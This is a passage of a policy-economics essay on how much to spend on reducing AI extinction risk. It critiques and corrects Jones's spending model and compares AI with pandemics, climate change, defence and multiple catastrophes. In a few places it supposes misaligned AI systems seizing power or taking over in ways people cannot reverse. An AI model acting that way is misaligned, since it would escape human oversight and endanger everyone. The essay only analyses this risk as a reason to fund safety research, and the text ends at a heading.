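Jones starts with the pandemic, when the United States lost nearly 4 percent of GDP as people stayed home and businesses closed in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large, so a similar sacrifice might be reasonable. In an earlier model of the pandemic, Jones and the economists Robert Hall and Peter Klenow used an early mortality estimate of 0.44 percent and found that society would be willing to give up 28 percent of GDP to avoid the deaths.

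Jones concedes that the comparison has many limitations. The pandemic was short, while spending on AI safety might have to continue for a decade, and there is little reason to think that 4 percent was the right amount. Chevalier adds that people who stayed at home mainly protected themselves, and that governments could give vaccines to their own citizens first. A country that prevents an AI catastrophe protects everyone, including countries that paid nothing. Lashkari, in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, points out that the costs of fighting Covid were much better defined than those of AI safety.

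The comparison with the pandemic also bases spending on the size of the danger and ignores how many deaths the lost output prevented. At moderate probabilities, it produces unworkable budgets. If a 0.3 percent risk justifies spending 4 percent of GDP, then a 35 percent risk would proportionally justify spending 467 percent. The pandemic shows that a rich country can bear a large economic loss to save lives, but it doesn't provide a way to choose a budget.

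### The choice between consumption and safety

The model has one typical person, who stands for everybody. Before the danger arrives, this person divides an income y between consumption c and safety spending x. If the catastrophe does not happen, they go on to enjoy the rest of their life, which has a value of V. They choose x to make the following sum as large as possible:

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V, where c + x = y

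Here u(c) is the wellbeing that comes from consuming c, δ(x) is the probability of extinction if everyone spends x, and β reduces the value of the future slightly because it comes later. At the best level of spending,

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V

The left side is the wellbeing a person loses by giving up one more dollar of consumption. The right side is the fall in risk that the dollar buys, multiplied by the value of the life it protects. Economists call this equation a first-order condition. If the right side is larger, the person should spend more on safety.

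Jones rewrites the condition in terms of s, the share of income that goes to safety:

s/(1 − s) = η × δ × value of remaining life, in years of consumption

The symbol η stands for the percentage by which the risk falls when safety spending rises by 1 percent. Parson found this quantity missing from Posner's method. For a rough lower limit on spending, Jones takes η as 0.01 and the risk as 1 percent. A life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of the average American's consumption, which is $56,000 a year. Multiplying η, the risk and 180 gives 1.8 percent of GDP.

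To get beyond a rough limit, the model needs a formula for how spending lowers the risk. Jones uses

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ0 + φδ0e^(−αNx)

The first term is the part of the risk that no amount of money can remove. The second is the removable part, which shrinks by the same proportion with every extra dollar. N is the number of people, so Nx is total spending, and α measures how effective that spending is. Because α is hard to guess directly, Jones works it out from ξ, the fraction of the removable risk that would disappear if society spent an entire year's GDP on safety.

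| Symbol | Meaning | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ0 | Risk of extinction with no safety spending | 1% | 0 to 2% |
| φ | Mitigable share | 50% | 0 to 100% |
| ξ | Fraction of the mitigable risk that one year's GDP would remove | 50% | 0 to 99% |
| V | Value of remaining life, in years of consumption | 180 | 90 to 270 |
| T | Years until the danger arrives | 10 | 5 to 20 |
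| β | Weight on the future | 0.99 per year | Fixed |
| θ | How fast extra consumption loses its value | 2 | Fixed |

When θ is 2, a dollar matters four times as much to someone whose consumption has halved. In the baseline, spending a year's GDP, about $31 trillion, would lower a 1 percent risk to 0.75 percent.

### Results at low risk

With these values, the best amount to spend is 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years, which leaves a risk of 0.67 percent. Changing one assumption at a time gives the following results.

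| Change from the baseline | Best spending, share of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only 20% of the risk is mitigable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the mitigable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the mitigable risk | 12.5% |
| Danger arrives in 5 years | 16.9% |
| Danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2% |
| Future people count, as a group the size of today's population | 29.5% |

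When spending is more effective at reducing risk, the best budget falls from 15.8 to 12.5 percent, because a smaller budget achieves most of the possible risk reduction. The size of the best budget is therefore a poor guide to how much good the spending does.

Jones then ran the model 10 million times, drawing the uncertain values at random from the ranges in the first table. On average, the best amount to spend was 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of runs, and zero in 33 percent. When he raised the maximum risk to 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent, and the share of runs where the best amount was zero fell to 13 percent.

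The 8.1 percent figure is the average of the best spending amounts across the runs. A government has to choose one amount before it knows which run's assumptions match reality, and the best single amount can differ from that average, so the figure is not a recommended budget.

### The model at 35 percent

Jones does not try risks above 10 percent, but his equation makes it easy to do so. With income set to 1, the best share s satisfies

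e^(αNs) = αN × φ × δ0 × βV × (1 − s)²

The baseline numbers go in as follows.

1. If a year's GDP removes half of the mitigable risk, αN is 10 × ln 2, or 6.93.
2. The typical person has 40 years to live now and 30 when the danger arrives, so the value of their remaining life falls from 180 to 135 years of consumption. Ten years of discounting at 1 percent reduces it to 122.
3. At a 1 percent risk, the number in front of (1 − s)² is 6.93 × 0.5 × 0.01 × 122, or 4.23.
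4. Trying different values of s shows that both sides equal about 3 when s is 0.158, which reproduces the published 15.8 percent.

For other risks, only the 4.23 changes. At a 10 percent risk it becomes 42.3, and the two sides are equal at 39.5 percent of GDP. At a 35 percent risk it becomes 148, and they are equal at 51.3 percent. That risk is 35 times the baseline, but spending is only slightly more than three times as high.

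Spending rises slowly as the estimated danger grows, so someone who thinks AI is 35 times as dangerous as their neighbour does should expect to want a budget less than 35 times as large. This happens for two reasons. When spending reaches 51 percent of GDP, the next dollar removes only one thirty-fifth as much risk as the first did. Consumption has also nearly halved by then, so giving up that dollar hurts about four times as much.

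The probability makes a bigger difference to whether any spending is worthwhile. Under this equation, a government facing a 1 percent risk should spend nothing if spending a year's GDP would remove less than about 15 percent of the mitigable risk. If the risk is 35 percent, it should spend nothing only if a year's GDP would remove less than about 0.5 percent.

### A mistake in the units

The answer of half of GDP for ten years is too high, because the equation uses ten years of spending to calculate the reduction in risk but only one year of spending to calculate the cost.

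In the baseline, spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years of GDP. Jones values removing all the mitigable risk at 0.6 years of GDP, so people would be paying more than twice what complete success is worth to them. The spending would remove only part of that risk, a third of a percentage point, which is worth about 0.4 years of GDP. His introduction avoids this mistake. It takes the $100,000 that a person would pay to avoid a 1 percent risk and spreads it over 10 or 20 years, which gives 5 to 10 percent of income a year for removing the whole risk.

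A result from information security supports the same conclusion. Gordon and Loeb showed in 2002 that, under broad assumptions, the best amount to spend on protection is never more than about 37 percent of the expected loss (*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026). With a 1 percent risk and a remaining life worth 122 years of consumption, the expected loss is 1.22 years, so the limit would be 0.45 years, less than a third of the published answer.

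Dividing the value of life by ten puts both sides of the equation in the same units. The table shows the effect. Its last column gives how much the first $100 billion would be worth in expected American lives, at $10 million each, under the baseline assumptions about effectiveness.

| Risk with no spending | Best spending a year, original equation | Best spending a year, corrected | Value of the first $100 billion |
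|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15.8% of GDP | 0 | $38 billion |
| 2% | 23.2% | 0 | $76 billion |
| 10% | 39.5% | 15.8% | $380 billion |
| 35% | 51.3% | 29.0% | $1.3 trillion |

The correction weakens the claim that even a 1 percent risk justifies very large spending. On the baseline assumptions, the best amount to spend is zero until the risk reaches about 2.4 percent. By a rough calculation, spending nothing would also be best in more than three quarters of the simulations with risks of up to 2 percent, up from a third.

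At a moderate risk of 35 percent, the corrected model still supports spending 29 percent of GDP a year, which would lower the risk to about 20 percent. The best amount falls to zero only if spending a year's GDP would remove less than about 4.6 percent of the mitigable risk, or if less than about 3.4 percent of the risk is mitigable at all. The level of risk therefore matters more than the original results suggest. Under Jones's assumptions about research, someone who puts the risk at 35 percent can support a huge budget, while someone who puts it at 1 percent should spend nothing.

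The running example also passes. If the risk is 35 percent, the baseline assumptions imply that spending $100 billion would reduce it by about 0.039 percentage points, nearly twice the 0.021 needed to break even on the strictest test. If the risk is 10 percent, the same spending would reduce it by 0.011 points, which is enough to pass only the easier tests. At 2 percent, the spending would fail every test.

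### Assumptions about what money buys

These results depend on two guesses, that half of the risk can be mitigated and that spending a year's GDP would remove half of that portion. Jones chose round numbers and tested wide ranges around them, which is reasonable when nobody has data. But no country has spent $31 trillion on a research problem, so nobody can say what it would achieve, and the running example involves extrapolating from that guess to a sum about 310 times smaller.

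The formula probably understates what small budgets can do. It treats the second $100 billion as almost exactly as useful as the first, since both are tiny next to a year's GDP, but in practice returns probably diminish much sooner. At a 1 percent risk, the formula implies that removing a hundredth of a percentage point costs roughly $900 billion, while Shulman and Thornley's package would do it for $8 billion to $40 billion. If their price is anywhere near right, some spending is worthwhile even at 1 percent, and the zeros in the table result mainly from Jones's formula and are a poor guide to what a government should do.

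For very large budgets, the formula probably errs in the other direction and overstates the benefit, because it puts no limit on how quickly society can use the money. At 29 percent of GDP, the United States would spend about $9 trillion in the first year, enough to pay 60 million people $150,000 each. Most of them would never have worked on AI. In a realistic version of the formula, the benefit would rise steeply at first and then barely increase with more spending, and the best budget would be much smaller than 29 percent of GDP.

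The mitigable share could also be much smaller when the risk is high, as in the fireworks warehouse example. If the share is 5 percent and the risk is 35 percent, the corrected model gives spending of 4.4 percent of GDP, which is still more than a hundred times the $10 billion a year in the running example.

Gans, who heard Jones present the model, raises a more basic doubt in *i think we will be ok*. He thinks the only known way to deal with the risk is to slow AI development dramatically, and he does not expect that to happen because AI is too valuable. If he is right, research would remove almost none of the risk, and the best research budget would be close to zero however likely catastrophe is. Jones doesn't specify what the money would pay for. DT Next's *Future-proofing*, a reprinted New York Times column, supposes that it would hire computer scientists, along with lawyers and diplomats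 to negotiate treaties. Their work could differ enormously in effectiveness, so a single value of ξ for all of it is hard to interpret.

Lashkari objects that safety spending is also hard to separate from decisions about AI development. In the model, people give up only consumption in exchange for safety. But most measures that safety researchers propose would also change how fast AI advances, so people could lose some of its benefits too. The objection applies less to a programme that funds only research than to one that includes restrictions.

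### One person and one date

The model treats everybody as one typical 40-year-old, which hides some of the cost. People with low incomes cannot give up 29 percent of their consumption as easily as the average American, and older people have fewer years to protect. The model also leaves out governments. Chevalier suggests that the natural way to apply it is for each country to spend in proportion to its GDP, but countries have reasons to let others pay. A government acting alone should work out what its spending would add to what others are likely to do.

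The timing of the danger matters more for a budget. In the model, the danger arrives all at once at the end of the period, so a dollar spent in year nine is as useful as a dollar spent in year one. If the catastrophe could happen at any time, money spent in year nine comes too late to prevent one in year four. Suppose the danger is spread evenly over ten years and spending on research protects people immediately. A dollar spent in the first year then protects against about 95 percent of the danger, and a dollar spent in the ninth against about 15 percent. A steady ten-year budget would achieve roughly half of what the model predicts.

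Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a danger that builds up over time. An AI company divides its computing power between developing stronger models, safety research and serving customers during 18 months of very fast progress. A regulator limits how much service customers may lose. Within that limit, moving computing power from customers to safety research, and doing more of the safety work early, lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the starting risk is lower. Early work helps more because it protects against all the danger still to come. These figures rest on assumed values, some taken from the AI Futures Project's judgements, so they illustrate the value of acting early but don't show how much safety research would achieve in practice.

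Lashkari also wants the model to allow for learning. People will learn more about the danger as AI develops, and what they learn will depend partly on what they build and fund. Jones's typical person decides once, knowing the probability of catastrophe and the effect of every dollar, whereas a government knows neither but can revise its decision every year.

The best budget depends on whether a government can find out if spending works before it commits. In the corrected model, suppose the risk is 35 percent and there is an even chance that spending does nothing. A government that could find out first should spend 29 percent of GDP if spending works and nothing if it doesn't, which averages 14.5 percent. A government that must commit to one budget without finding out should spend about 22 percent. An optimal total therefore gives little help in setting next year's budget, which also depends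 on how many good projects are ready, how soon the danger might come and what the government would learn from the spending.

### Buying information first

Asteroid defence shows how a government can spend in stages. As Chevalier recounts, Congress told NASA in 2005 to find and track at least 90 percent of near-Earth objects 140 metres or more across. Serious work on deflecting them began in 2015. In 2022 the DART mission changed the path of a harmless asteroid large enough to destroy a city, and in 2024 Europe launched a second mission to examine the result. The United States spent less than $2 billion on planetary defence from 2015 to 2024, and learned that deflection can work before it had to decide whether to pay for a larger system.

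The order makes sense for AI, but waiting is more dangerous than it is with asteroids. Astronomers can often predict an asteroid's path years ahead, and harmless asteroids obey the same physics as deadly ones, but an alignment method that works on today's AI systems may fail on more capable ones. The first stage can also become an excuse for never reaching the second. The asteroid programme is a warning, because Congress left the 2005 survey largely unfunded at first.

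How long to wait for evidence depends on how much benefit would be lost by waiting. Suppose ministers think the $100 billion programme has a one in five chance of removing 0.2 percentage points of risk and a four in five chance of doing nothing. They could spend it all at once, or spend $10 billion on a trial and release the other $90 billion only if the trial succeeds. The trial lowers the expected cost from $100 billion to $28 billion. If the programme works, though, the delay loses part of its benefit.

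On the strictest valuation, removing 0.2 points is worth about $950 billion, so the trial is the better choice if the delay loses less than 38 percent of that benefit. On the simplest valuation, the benefit is $6.8 trillion, and losing just over 5 percent of it would cancel the saving. When so much is at stake, saving money is a weak reason to delay. Better reasons to start small are that good projects are scarce at first and that funders can use early results to direct later money to work that succeeds.

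The two papers by Gan suggest that a government should measure early whether safety research makes AI safer and whether it also speeds AI up. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* considers a regulator who wants to limit both the danger from AI and the delay to its progress, but doesn't know how productive safety research is. Guaranteeing both limits at the lowest productivity the paper's main policy can handle costs customers 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services. If the regulator could establish that productivity was at the paper's central value, the cost would fall to about 4 percent. In Gan's other model, committing a fixed share to safety before knowing its productivity costs little, unless safety work also makes AI more capable.

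For the running example, a staged budget might look like this.

| Years | Budget a year | What the money buys | Decision at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4 billion | Several competing approaches, training for researchers, independent testing | Drop projects whose results other teams cannot reproduce |
| 2 | $8 billion | Larger trials, including tests of whether methods still work on stronger AI systems | Expand, redirect or stop each line of work |
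| 3 to 6 | $14 billion | The approaches that have held up, and new ones to replace those that failed | Decide whether the remaining danger justifies the rest |
| 7 to 10 | $8 billion | Work on newer systems, and maintenance of what already works | Renew or close the programme |

The total is $100 billion. The first year's budget is more than twice what the listed private funders expect to give in 2026, so it would test how fast the field can grow. Spending peaks in years three to six, before 2033, the February summit's median date for AI that can do nearly all jobs. A plan that saved most of the money for the last few years could deliver it too late.

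Ministers should set the conditions for each decision in advance, since researchers whose jobs depend on a programme will tend to find reasons to continue it. They should also let officials spend later funding early, without new legislation, if AI advances faster than expected. After a disappointing first year, ministers should question particular approaches before they question the whole programme, because even a small remaining chance of success can justify the cost when the risk is 35 percent. If several unrelated approaches all fail on stronger systems, ministers should lower their estimate of how much of the risk can be mitigated and move the unspent money elsewhere.

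## Comparing the case with climate change and other dangers

Even if spending the $100 billion on AI research passes a cost-benefit test, the money might do more good if spent on wind farms, vaccine factories or warships. Climate change is the usual comparison. Advocates of AI funding often argue that the world spends enormous sums to prevent a climate catastrophe that will probably never happen, so it should be willing to do the same for AI.

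This misdescribes both dangers. A 35 percent risk is slightly higher than the chance of rolling a one or a two with a die, so it is not low. Serious climate harm is already happening. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, found in its latest full assessment, completed in 2023, that human activity had warmed the planet by about 1.1°C and was already affecting extreme weather in every region. Only human extinction, or a collapse from which humanity never recovers, is a low-probability result of climate change.

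### Extinction and lesser disasters

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord estimated the chance that each of several dangers would cause an existential catastrophe within a century. Participants in the 2022 forecasting tournament answered a narrower question, estimating the chance that a danger would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100. The table shows Ord's estimates beside the superforecasters' medians. Most of the medians come from a reader's list in the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

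| Cause | Ord, existential catastrophe | Superforecasters, extinction |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 0.38% |
| Engineered pathogens | about 3% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.074% |
| Climate change | 0.1% | Not asked |
| All causes | about 16% | 1% |

Ord and the superforecasters disagree about the size of nearly every risk, but both put AI first, as did the tournament's experts. The experts' medians were 3 percent for AI and 0.55 percent for nuclear war, so they, like the superforecasters, thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute found that people who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high estimates for nuclear and biological risks too. A government can therefore have a little more confidence that AI belongs near the top of the list than in any particular percentage. The order of the other risks is less certain.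 Ord thinks engineered pathogens are about 30 times as dangerous as nuclear war, while the superforecasters think they are about a seventh as dangerous.

On climate change, the tournament's organisers asked how much the planet would warm, and the experts and superforecasters largely agreed. Alexander writes in *The Extinction Tournament* that the two groups gave similar answers where there was clear historical data. They diverged on things that have never happened, such as global nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI catastrophe. Natural pandemics are in between. From past plagues, Alexander estimates about a 20 percent chance of a severe one by 2100. The experts said 8 percent and the superforecasters 4 percent, and he finds both reasonable because medicine has improved.

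Extinction is a poor measure of the harm climate change will do, and so are some of the definitions of lesser disasters. Alexander doubts that anything in recorded history would meet the tournament's definition of a catastrophe, which has a five-year limit, because the Black Death and the Mongol conquests each killed about a fifth of humanity but took decades. Climate change could in principle do as much damage as the Black Death without meeting the definition.

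A danger that is certain to cost 2 percent of the world's income has the same expected cost as one with a 2 percent chance of destroying all of it, whether the harm is sudden or slow. The case for cutting emissions rests mostly on certain but partial harm, so it does not need a high probability of extinction.

### Evidence, speed and recovery

Climate scientists know what causes the danger and can measure that cause. They track the carbon dioxide in the air, compare their models' forecasts with later temperatures, and use ice cores to study the climate of hundreds of thousands of years ago. AI researchers have no agreed equivalent of carbon dioxide to measure. They can measure what AI systems can do and how often the systems misbehave in tests, but they have no established theory for converting those measurements into a probability of takeover.

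The advantage is smaller when it comes to damage. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, complained that economists take a formula for the harm from small rises in temperature and extend it to enormous ones. The usual formula multiplies human welfare by

1/(1 + γT²)

where T is the warming in degrees and economists choose γ to match a modest loss at 2 or 3°C. If 2.5°C of warming costs 2 percent of welfare, the formula puts the cost of 10°C at only about 25 percent. Weitzman thought that warming of 10 to 20°C within a couple of centuries would "effectively destroy planet Earth as we know it". Nobody has observed a civilisation at such temperatures, so the damage estimates for extreme warming are guesses, much like estimates of what a misaligned AI would do with its power.

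Climate change also develops slowly, which gives governments time to learn and change course. But the climate takes centuries to respond fully to the gases already in the air, so a government that waits for proof of disaster may be too late to prevent it. The critical period for AI could be far shorter. Gan's model of AI companies covers 18 months of very fast progress, and many governments need longer than that to plan and fund a research programme.

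The two dangers also differ in how far people could recover. Much of the warming would last for centuries and lost species would not return, but survivors could move, adapt and rebuild. Human extinction would be permanent, and people might never regain control from AI systems that had taken it. Lesser AI accidents may be easier to undo than climate damage, because people can withdraw a faulty system much faster than they can remove carbon dioxide from the air.

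### What climate money buys

The world invested just over $2 trillion in addressing climate change in 2024 and about $2.06 trillion in 2025, according to *Global Landscape of Climate Finance 2026* (Abraham, de Aragão Fernandes and colleagues, 2026). That is more than 1,100 times the $1.8 billion that the main funders of AI safety expect to give in 2026. Someone who thinks AI is the greater threat to human survival could easily take this as proof that society's priorities are backwards.

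But the two sums are spent on different things. Of the 2024 total, $954 billion went to energy systems, $497 billion to transport and $364 billion to buildings and infrastructure, mostly to buy and install equipment that already works. Households alone spent about $332 billion on things like electric cars, heat pumps and solar panels. The buyer of an electric car gets transport as well as lower emissions, and would often have bought some other car anyway. The world is therefore giving up much less than $2 trillion a year to limit climate change. Research into keeping AI under control gives its funders no comparable benefit beyond the reduction in risk.

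Research into clean energy would make a fairer comparison. If it accounted for even 1 percent of climate finance, it would receive about $21 billion a year, which is over 11 times what the AI safety funders expect to give but only about twice the yearly cost of the government's programme. By this comparison, AI safety probably still looks neglected today, but it might not with the programme added.

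Climate spending has also produced measurable results. Between 2010 and 2024, the cost of electricity fell by about 90 percent for solar panels and 70 percent for onshore wind, and the cost of battery storage fell by 93 percent. Abraham and colleagues give early public support and investment much of the credit for making renewable energy competitive. This shows that governments can speed up a technology when they know what they want it to do and can measure its price. Alignment research has no comparable measure, so a government could fund it for years without knowing how much progress researchers had made.

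Because private investors now pay for much of the world's solar and wind power, Abraham and colleagues suggest moving public money towards areas where investors still hesitate, such as heavy industry, farming and waste. The same reasoning supports funding AI research that companies would not fund themselves. Climate change still needs more investment overall. The lowest estimate of what the world needs to invest is $6.2 trillion a year by 2035, three times the present amount, and only $64 billion went to adapting to a warmer climate in 2024.

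### Stern and Nordhaus on the distant future

Economists have argued for twenty years about how to value climate damage in the distant future. In a 2006 review for the British government, the economist Nicholas Stern called for sharp, immediate cuts in emissions. Nordhaus (2006) replied in *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change* that this conclusion depended on a near-zero discount rate.

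Stern's preferred discount rate was 1.4 percent a year, according to *Debating Climate Economics* (2019), much lower than the rates in traditional climate models. Most of it came from the expectation that future people will be richer and will miss a dollar less. Almost none came from valuing people less because they live later, which Stern thought unethical. Avoiding $100 of damage a century from now is worth $25 today at 1.4 percent, but only about $5 at 3 percent, so the choice of rate can easily determine whether a cut in emissions is worth its cost.

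Nordhaus thought such a low rate led to absurd results. The Cato Institute's *Nordhaus vs. Stern* quotes a passage in which he imagines a flaw in the climate that will cost the world 0.01 percent of its output every year, starting in 2200. He calculates that, by Stern's method, removing the flaw would be worth about $7 trillion today. Few governments would ask today's taxpayers for that much to spare people two centuries away a loss they would barely notice, though someone who shares Stern's ethics could answer that a small loss that continues forever adds up to a large one.

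The choice of discount rate matters much less for AI if the greatest danger comes in the 2030s than if it comes late in the century, and the same is true of the programme's break-even.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Weitzman, an economist at Harvard, thought the dispute over discounting mattered less than the small chance of extreme warming. His argument is about climate sensitivity, or how much the planet would eventually warm if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled. In 2007 the IPCC's best estimate was 3°C, but it could not rule out values well above 4.5°C. Weitzman averaged the upper ends of 22 studies and got about a 5 percent chance that sensitivity was above 7°C and a 1 percent chance that it was above 10°C. When he included the gases that warming would release from frozen soils and other natural stores, his figures rose to a 5 percent chance of more than 10°C of warming and a 1 percent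 chance of more than 20°C. He called these "wildly uncertain, unbelievably crude ballpark estimates".

Most people would respond to such rough numbers by giving them little weight. Weitzman's "dismal theorem" implies that they should do the opposite. It works as follows:

1. Scientists have to estimate how widely the possible outcomes are spread, and they have only a limited number of observations to do it with.
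2. The true spread could be wider than their estimate. Once they allow for this, very bad outcomes become more likely, and the probability of even worse ones falls only slowly. Statisticians call this a fat tail.
3. People suffer more from each further loss of consumption than from the one before, so the harm grows very steeply as outcomes get worse.
4. In a fat enough tail, the harm grows at least as fast as the probability shrinks. However bad the outcomes an economist has already counted, the worse ones still add as much or more to the expected loss.

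Strictly, the theorem is about how much people would give up today for one guaranteed extra unit of consumption in the future. That amount grows without limit as the economist includes worse and worse outcomes. The invented numbers below show how this happens, using a formula in which the loss of wellbeing grows about tenfold each time consumption falls by 90%.

| Consumption falls to | Loss of wellbeing | Probability, fat tail | Expected loss, fat tail | Probability, thin tail | Expected loss, thin tail |
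|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 10 | 1% | 0.1 | 1% | 0.1 |
| One hundredth | 100 | 0.1% | 0.1 | 0.01% | 0.01 |
| One thousandth | 1,000 | 0.01% | 0.1 | 0.00001% | 0.0001 |

An economist who adds up only the first two rows misses almost none of the total if the tail is thin, but if the tail is fat, every further row adds another 0.1, so the total depends on where the economist stops.

To get a finite answer, Weitzman set a floor below which consumption cannot fall, and tied it to the value of civilisation, by analogy with the value of a statistical life. If that value is 1,000 times a year's consumption per person, people would give up 83 percent of their consumption to remove a 0.5 percent chance of the end of civilisation. At 100 times, which is closer to ordinary estimates for a single life, his formula gives about 33 percent. Nobody knows which value is right, and he thought this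 ignorance could easily matter more than the discount rate. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to that version of them.

### Nordhaus's reply

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, agreed that unlikely disasters can matter a great deal but denied that the theorem applies to climate change. The theorem assumes that harm has no limit as consumption approaches zero. If that were so, society should pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid, no matter how small the chance that it would hit. People do not behave this way, and Nordhaus did not think they should.

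Nordhaus also disputed Weitzman's climate figures, arguing that averaging the upper ends of 22 studies exaggerates the uncertainty, because studies that draw on different evidence should together give a more precise answer than a typical one alone. From 400,000 years of ice-core data, he calculated that climate sensitivity is very unlikely to exceed about 12°C, which removes the endless tail of higher values. He also looked at economic collapses in 188 countries since 1950 and found that severe ones were surprisingly common, but the very worst were not common enough to produce Weitzman's result.

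Weitzman had expected this kind of answer. Putting a limit on the harm or on the temperature makes an infinite expected loss finite, but the loss may still be huge, and its size may depend mostly on the limit. Nordhaus is probably right that the expected loss from climate change is finite, and Weitzman is right that a finite expected loss can still come mostly from unlikely outcomes.

Later research has favored Nordhaus's position. By 2021 the IPCC considered it very likely that climate sensitivity was between 2 and 5°C, which makes Weitzman's 5 percent chance of more than 7°C much less plausible. But sensitivity is only part of the danger. In *Climate Endgame*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) argue that scientists still understand the worst cases poorly. They point out that changes in climate contributed to the collapse of several past societies and to all five of the great mass extinctions.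 They do not claim that collapse is likely, but they want researchers to study how likely it is and how it might happen, because managing a risk sensibly requires examining its worst outcomes.

### What carries over to AI

Kemp and colleagues' advice applies to AI with little change. Weitzman's warning against treating a small, imprecise probability as zero also applies, mainly to people with low estimates of the risk. By Weitzman's formula, removing the superforecasters' 0.38 percent risk of extinction from AI would be worth 28 percent of consumption if civilisation is worth 100 times a year's consumption, and 79 percent if it is worth 1,000 times. A forecaster can therefore think AI catastrophe very unlikely and still have reason to want it studied, though these figures are not budgets, because they assume that the whole risk disappears.

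If the chance of an AI catastrophe is 35 percent, catastrophe is one of the main things that could happen, so the case for funding hardly depends on improbable extremes. The uncertainty is about the 35 percent estimate itself. Climate scientists reduced their uncertainty about climate sensitivity by collecting measurements and improving their models. AI researchers have much less to work with, so their estimates may not converge before the danger arrives.

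Nordhaus pointed out that Weitzman's theorem does not model any policy. Parson's rule therefore still applies to both AI and climate change. Under that rule, spending on a risk is wasted if nothing can reduce it, however large the expected harm.

Weitzman ranked AI below climate change. He listed "runaway computer systems" among about half a dozen dangers that might be as bad at their worst, but said his intuition was to worry more about the climate. He explained this only for genetically modified crops and asteroids. Evolution gives people reason to think a disaster from modified crops is very unlikely, and the record of past impacts does the same for asteroids. There is no similar reassurance about AI systems more capable than people. Weitzman's test was how little past experience can tell us about the worst outcomes, and by that test AI belongs with climate change rather than with asteroids.

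### The comparison with defence

Governments also spend heavily to prepare for wars they hope never to fight. In *The AI Belief-Consistency Letter*, an open letter to policymakers, Lee compares an American military budget of about $800 billion a year with AI safety spending of about $0.1 billion. Lee argues that anyone who supports this allocation must believe the risk from AI is 8,000 times smaller than the military risk. If the military risk is as bad as an 8 percent chance, by 2100, of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, the chance of an equally bad AI catastrophe would have to be 0.001 percent, far below the estimates of experts, superforecasters and the public.

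Readers objected that a budget should depend on what extra money achieves, not on the size of the danger. Lee addresses this in a footnote that assumes a 10 percent increase in spending would cut both risks by a similar proportion. But 10 percent of the AI budget was only $10 million. If that sum removed a tenth of a 2 percent risk, each 0.01 percentage point of risk reduction would cost $500,000, less than a third of NunoSempere's lowest estimate.

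A weaker version of the argument is more convincing. Suppose a 10 percent increase for AI safety does only a hundredth as much, proportionally, as a 10 percent increase for the military. If $800 billion is the right military budget, the right AI budget is

$800 billion × (AI risk ÷ 8%) × 1/100

With a 2 percent AI risk, this comes to $2 billion a year, close to what private funders now expect to give. With a 10 percent risk it comes to $10 billion, the same as the government's programme, and with a 35 percent risk, $35 billion.

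The argument's weak point is its assumption that $800 billion is the right amount to spend on defence. One reader noted that politicians also support military spending because it rewards their constituents and makes them look good. A rival country may respond to a larger army by building up its own, which cancels part of the benefit. The defence budget is therefore not a reliable measure of what safety is worth.

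### Why catastrophes cannot be judged one at a time

So far each danger has been assessed separately. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that this approach can give the wrong answer when prevention is expensive. Suppose two disasters are certain to happen at some future date unless society prevents them, and each would halve consumption. Preventing either one costs 35 percent of consumption now and 35 percent at that later date. Facing both disasters, society would be willing to give up as much as 40 percent to prevent one of them, so preventing either one seems worth the cost.

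Martin and Pindyck measure wellbeing at each date as minus one divided by consumption, so that losses hurt more as people get poorer. They then add the values for the two dates, and the best choice is the one whose total is closest to zero.

| Choice | Consumption now | Consumption later | Total wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| Prevent one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
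| Prevent both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

Preventing only one disaster is best, even though each project passes the test on its own. Once society has paid for the first, it is poorer, and it would give up at most 33 percent of what remains to prevent the second, which is less than the 35 percent it would cost.

Dealing with the worst danger first is not always right either. In another of their examples, society does best by preventing the second and third of three catastrophes but not the first, even though the first would be the best choice if it could prevent only one. Small projects that are each worthwhile alone may not all be worth doing together. If society faced a large number of identical dangers, and removing each on its own was worth 2 percent of consumption but cost 1.5 percent, it should remove only 17 of them.

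Martin and Pindyck also applied their method to seven real dangers: a very deadly virus, a climate catastrophe, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods, storms and earthquakes. AI was not among them. Preventing any one of the seven was worth more than it cost, but preventing all of them was not the best plan. If society moderately dislikes large losses, the best plan is to prevent all but the climate catastrophe and earthquakes. If it dislikes them more strongly, it should prevent the climate catastrophe but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes. Martin and Pindyck stress that their inputs are rough, and small changes to them could produce a different list.

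The AI programme would cost about 0.03 percent of GDP, so it would hardly affect what a country could spend on anything else. But large commitments elsewhere could raise the ratio of benefits to costs that the programme needs. If society had already prevented every danger on Martin and Pindyck's recommended list, any further project would need benefits of about 1.45 times its costs under their rule with the moderate dislike of losses, and 4.8 times with the stronger one. The programme's strictest break-even risk reduction would then rise from 0.021 percentage points to 0.03 or 0.10. Under Jones's assumptions, the programme removes about 0.039 points of a 35 percent risk, which is enough for the 0.03 threshold but not for 0.10. No government has come close to preventing everything on the list, so the real adjustment should be smaller.

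### Objections to making the comparison

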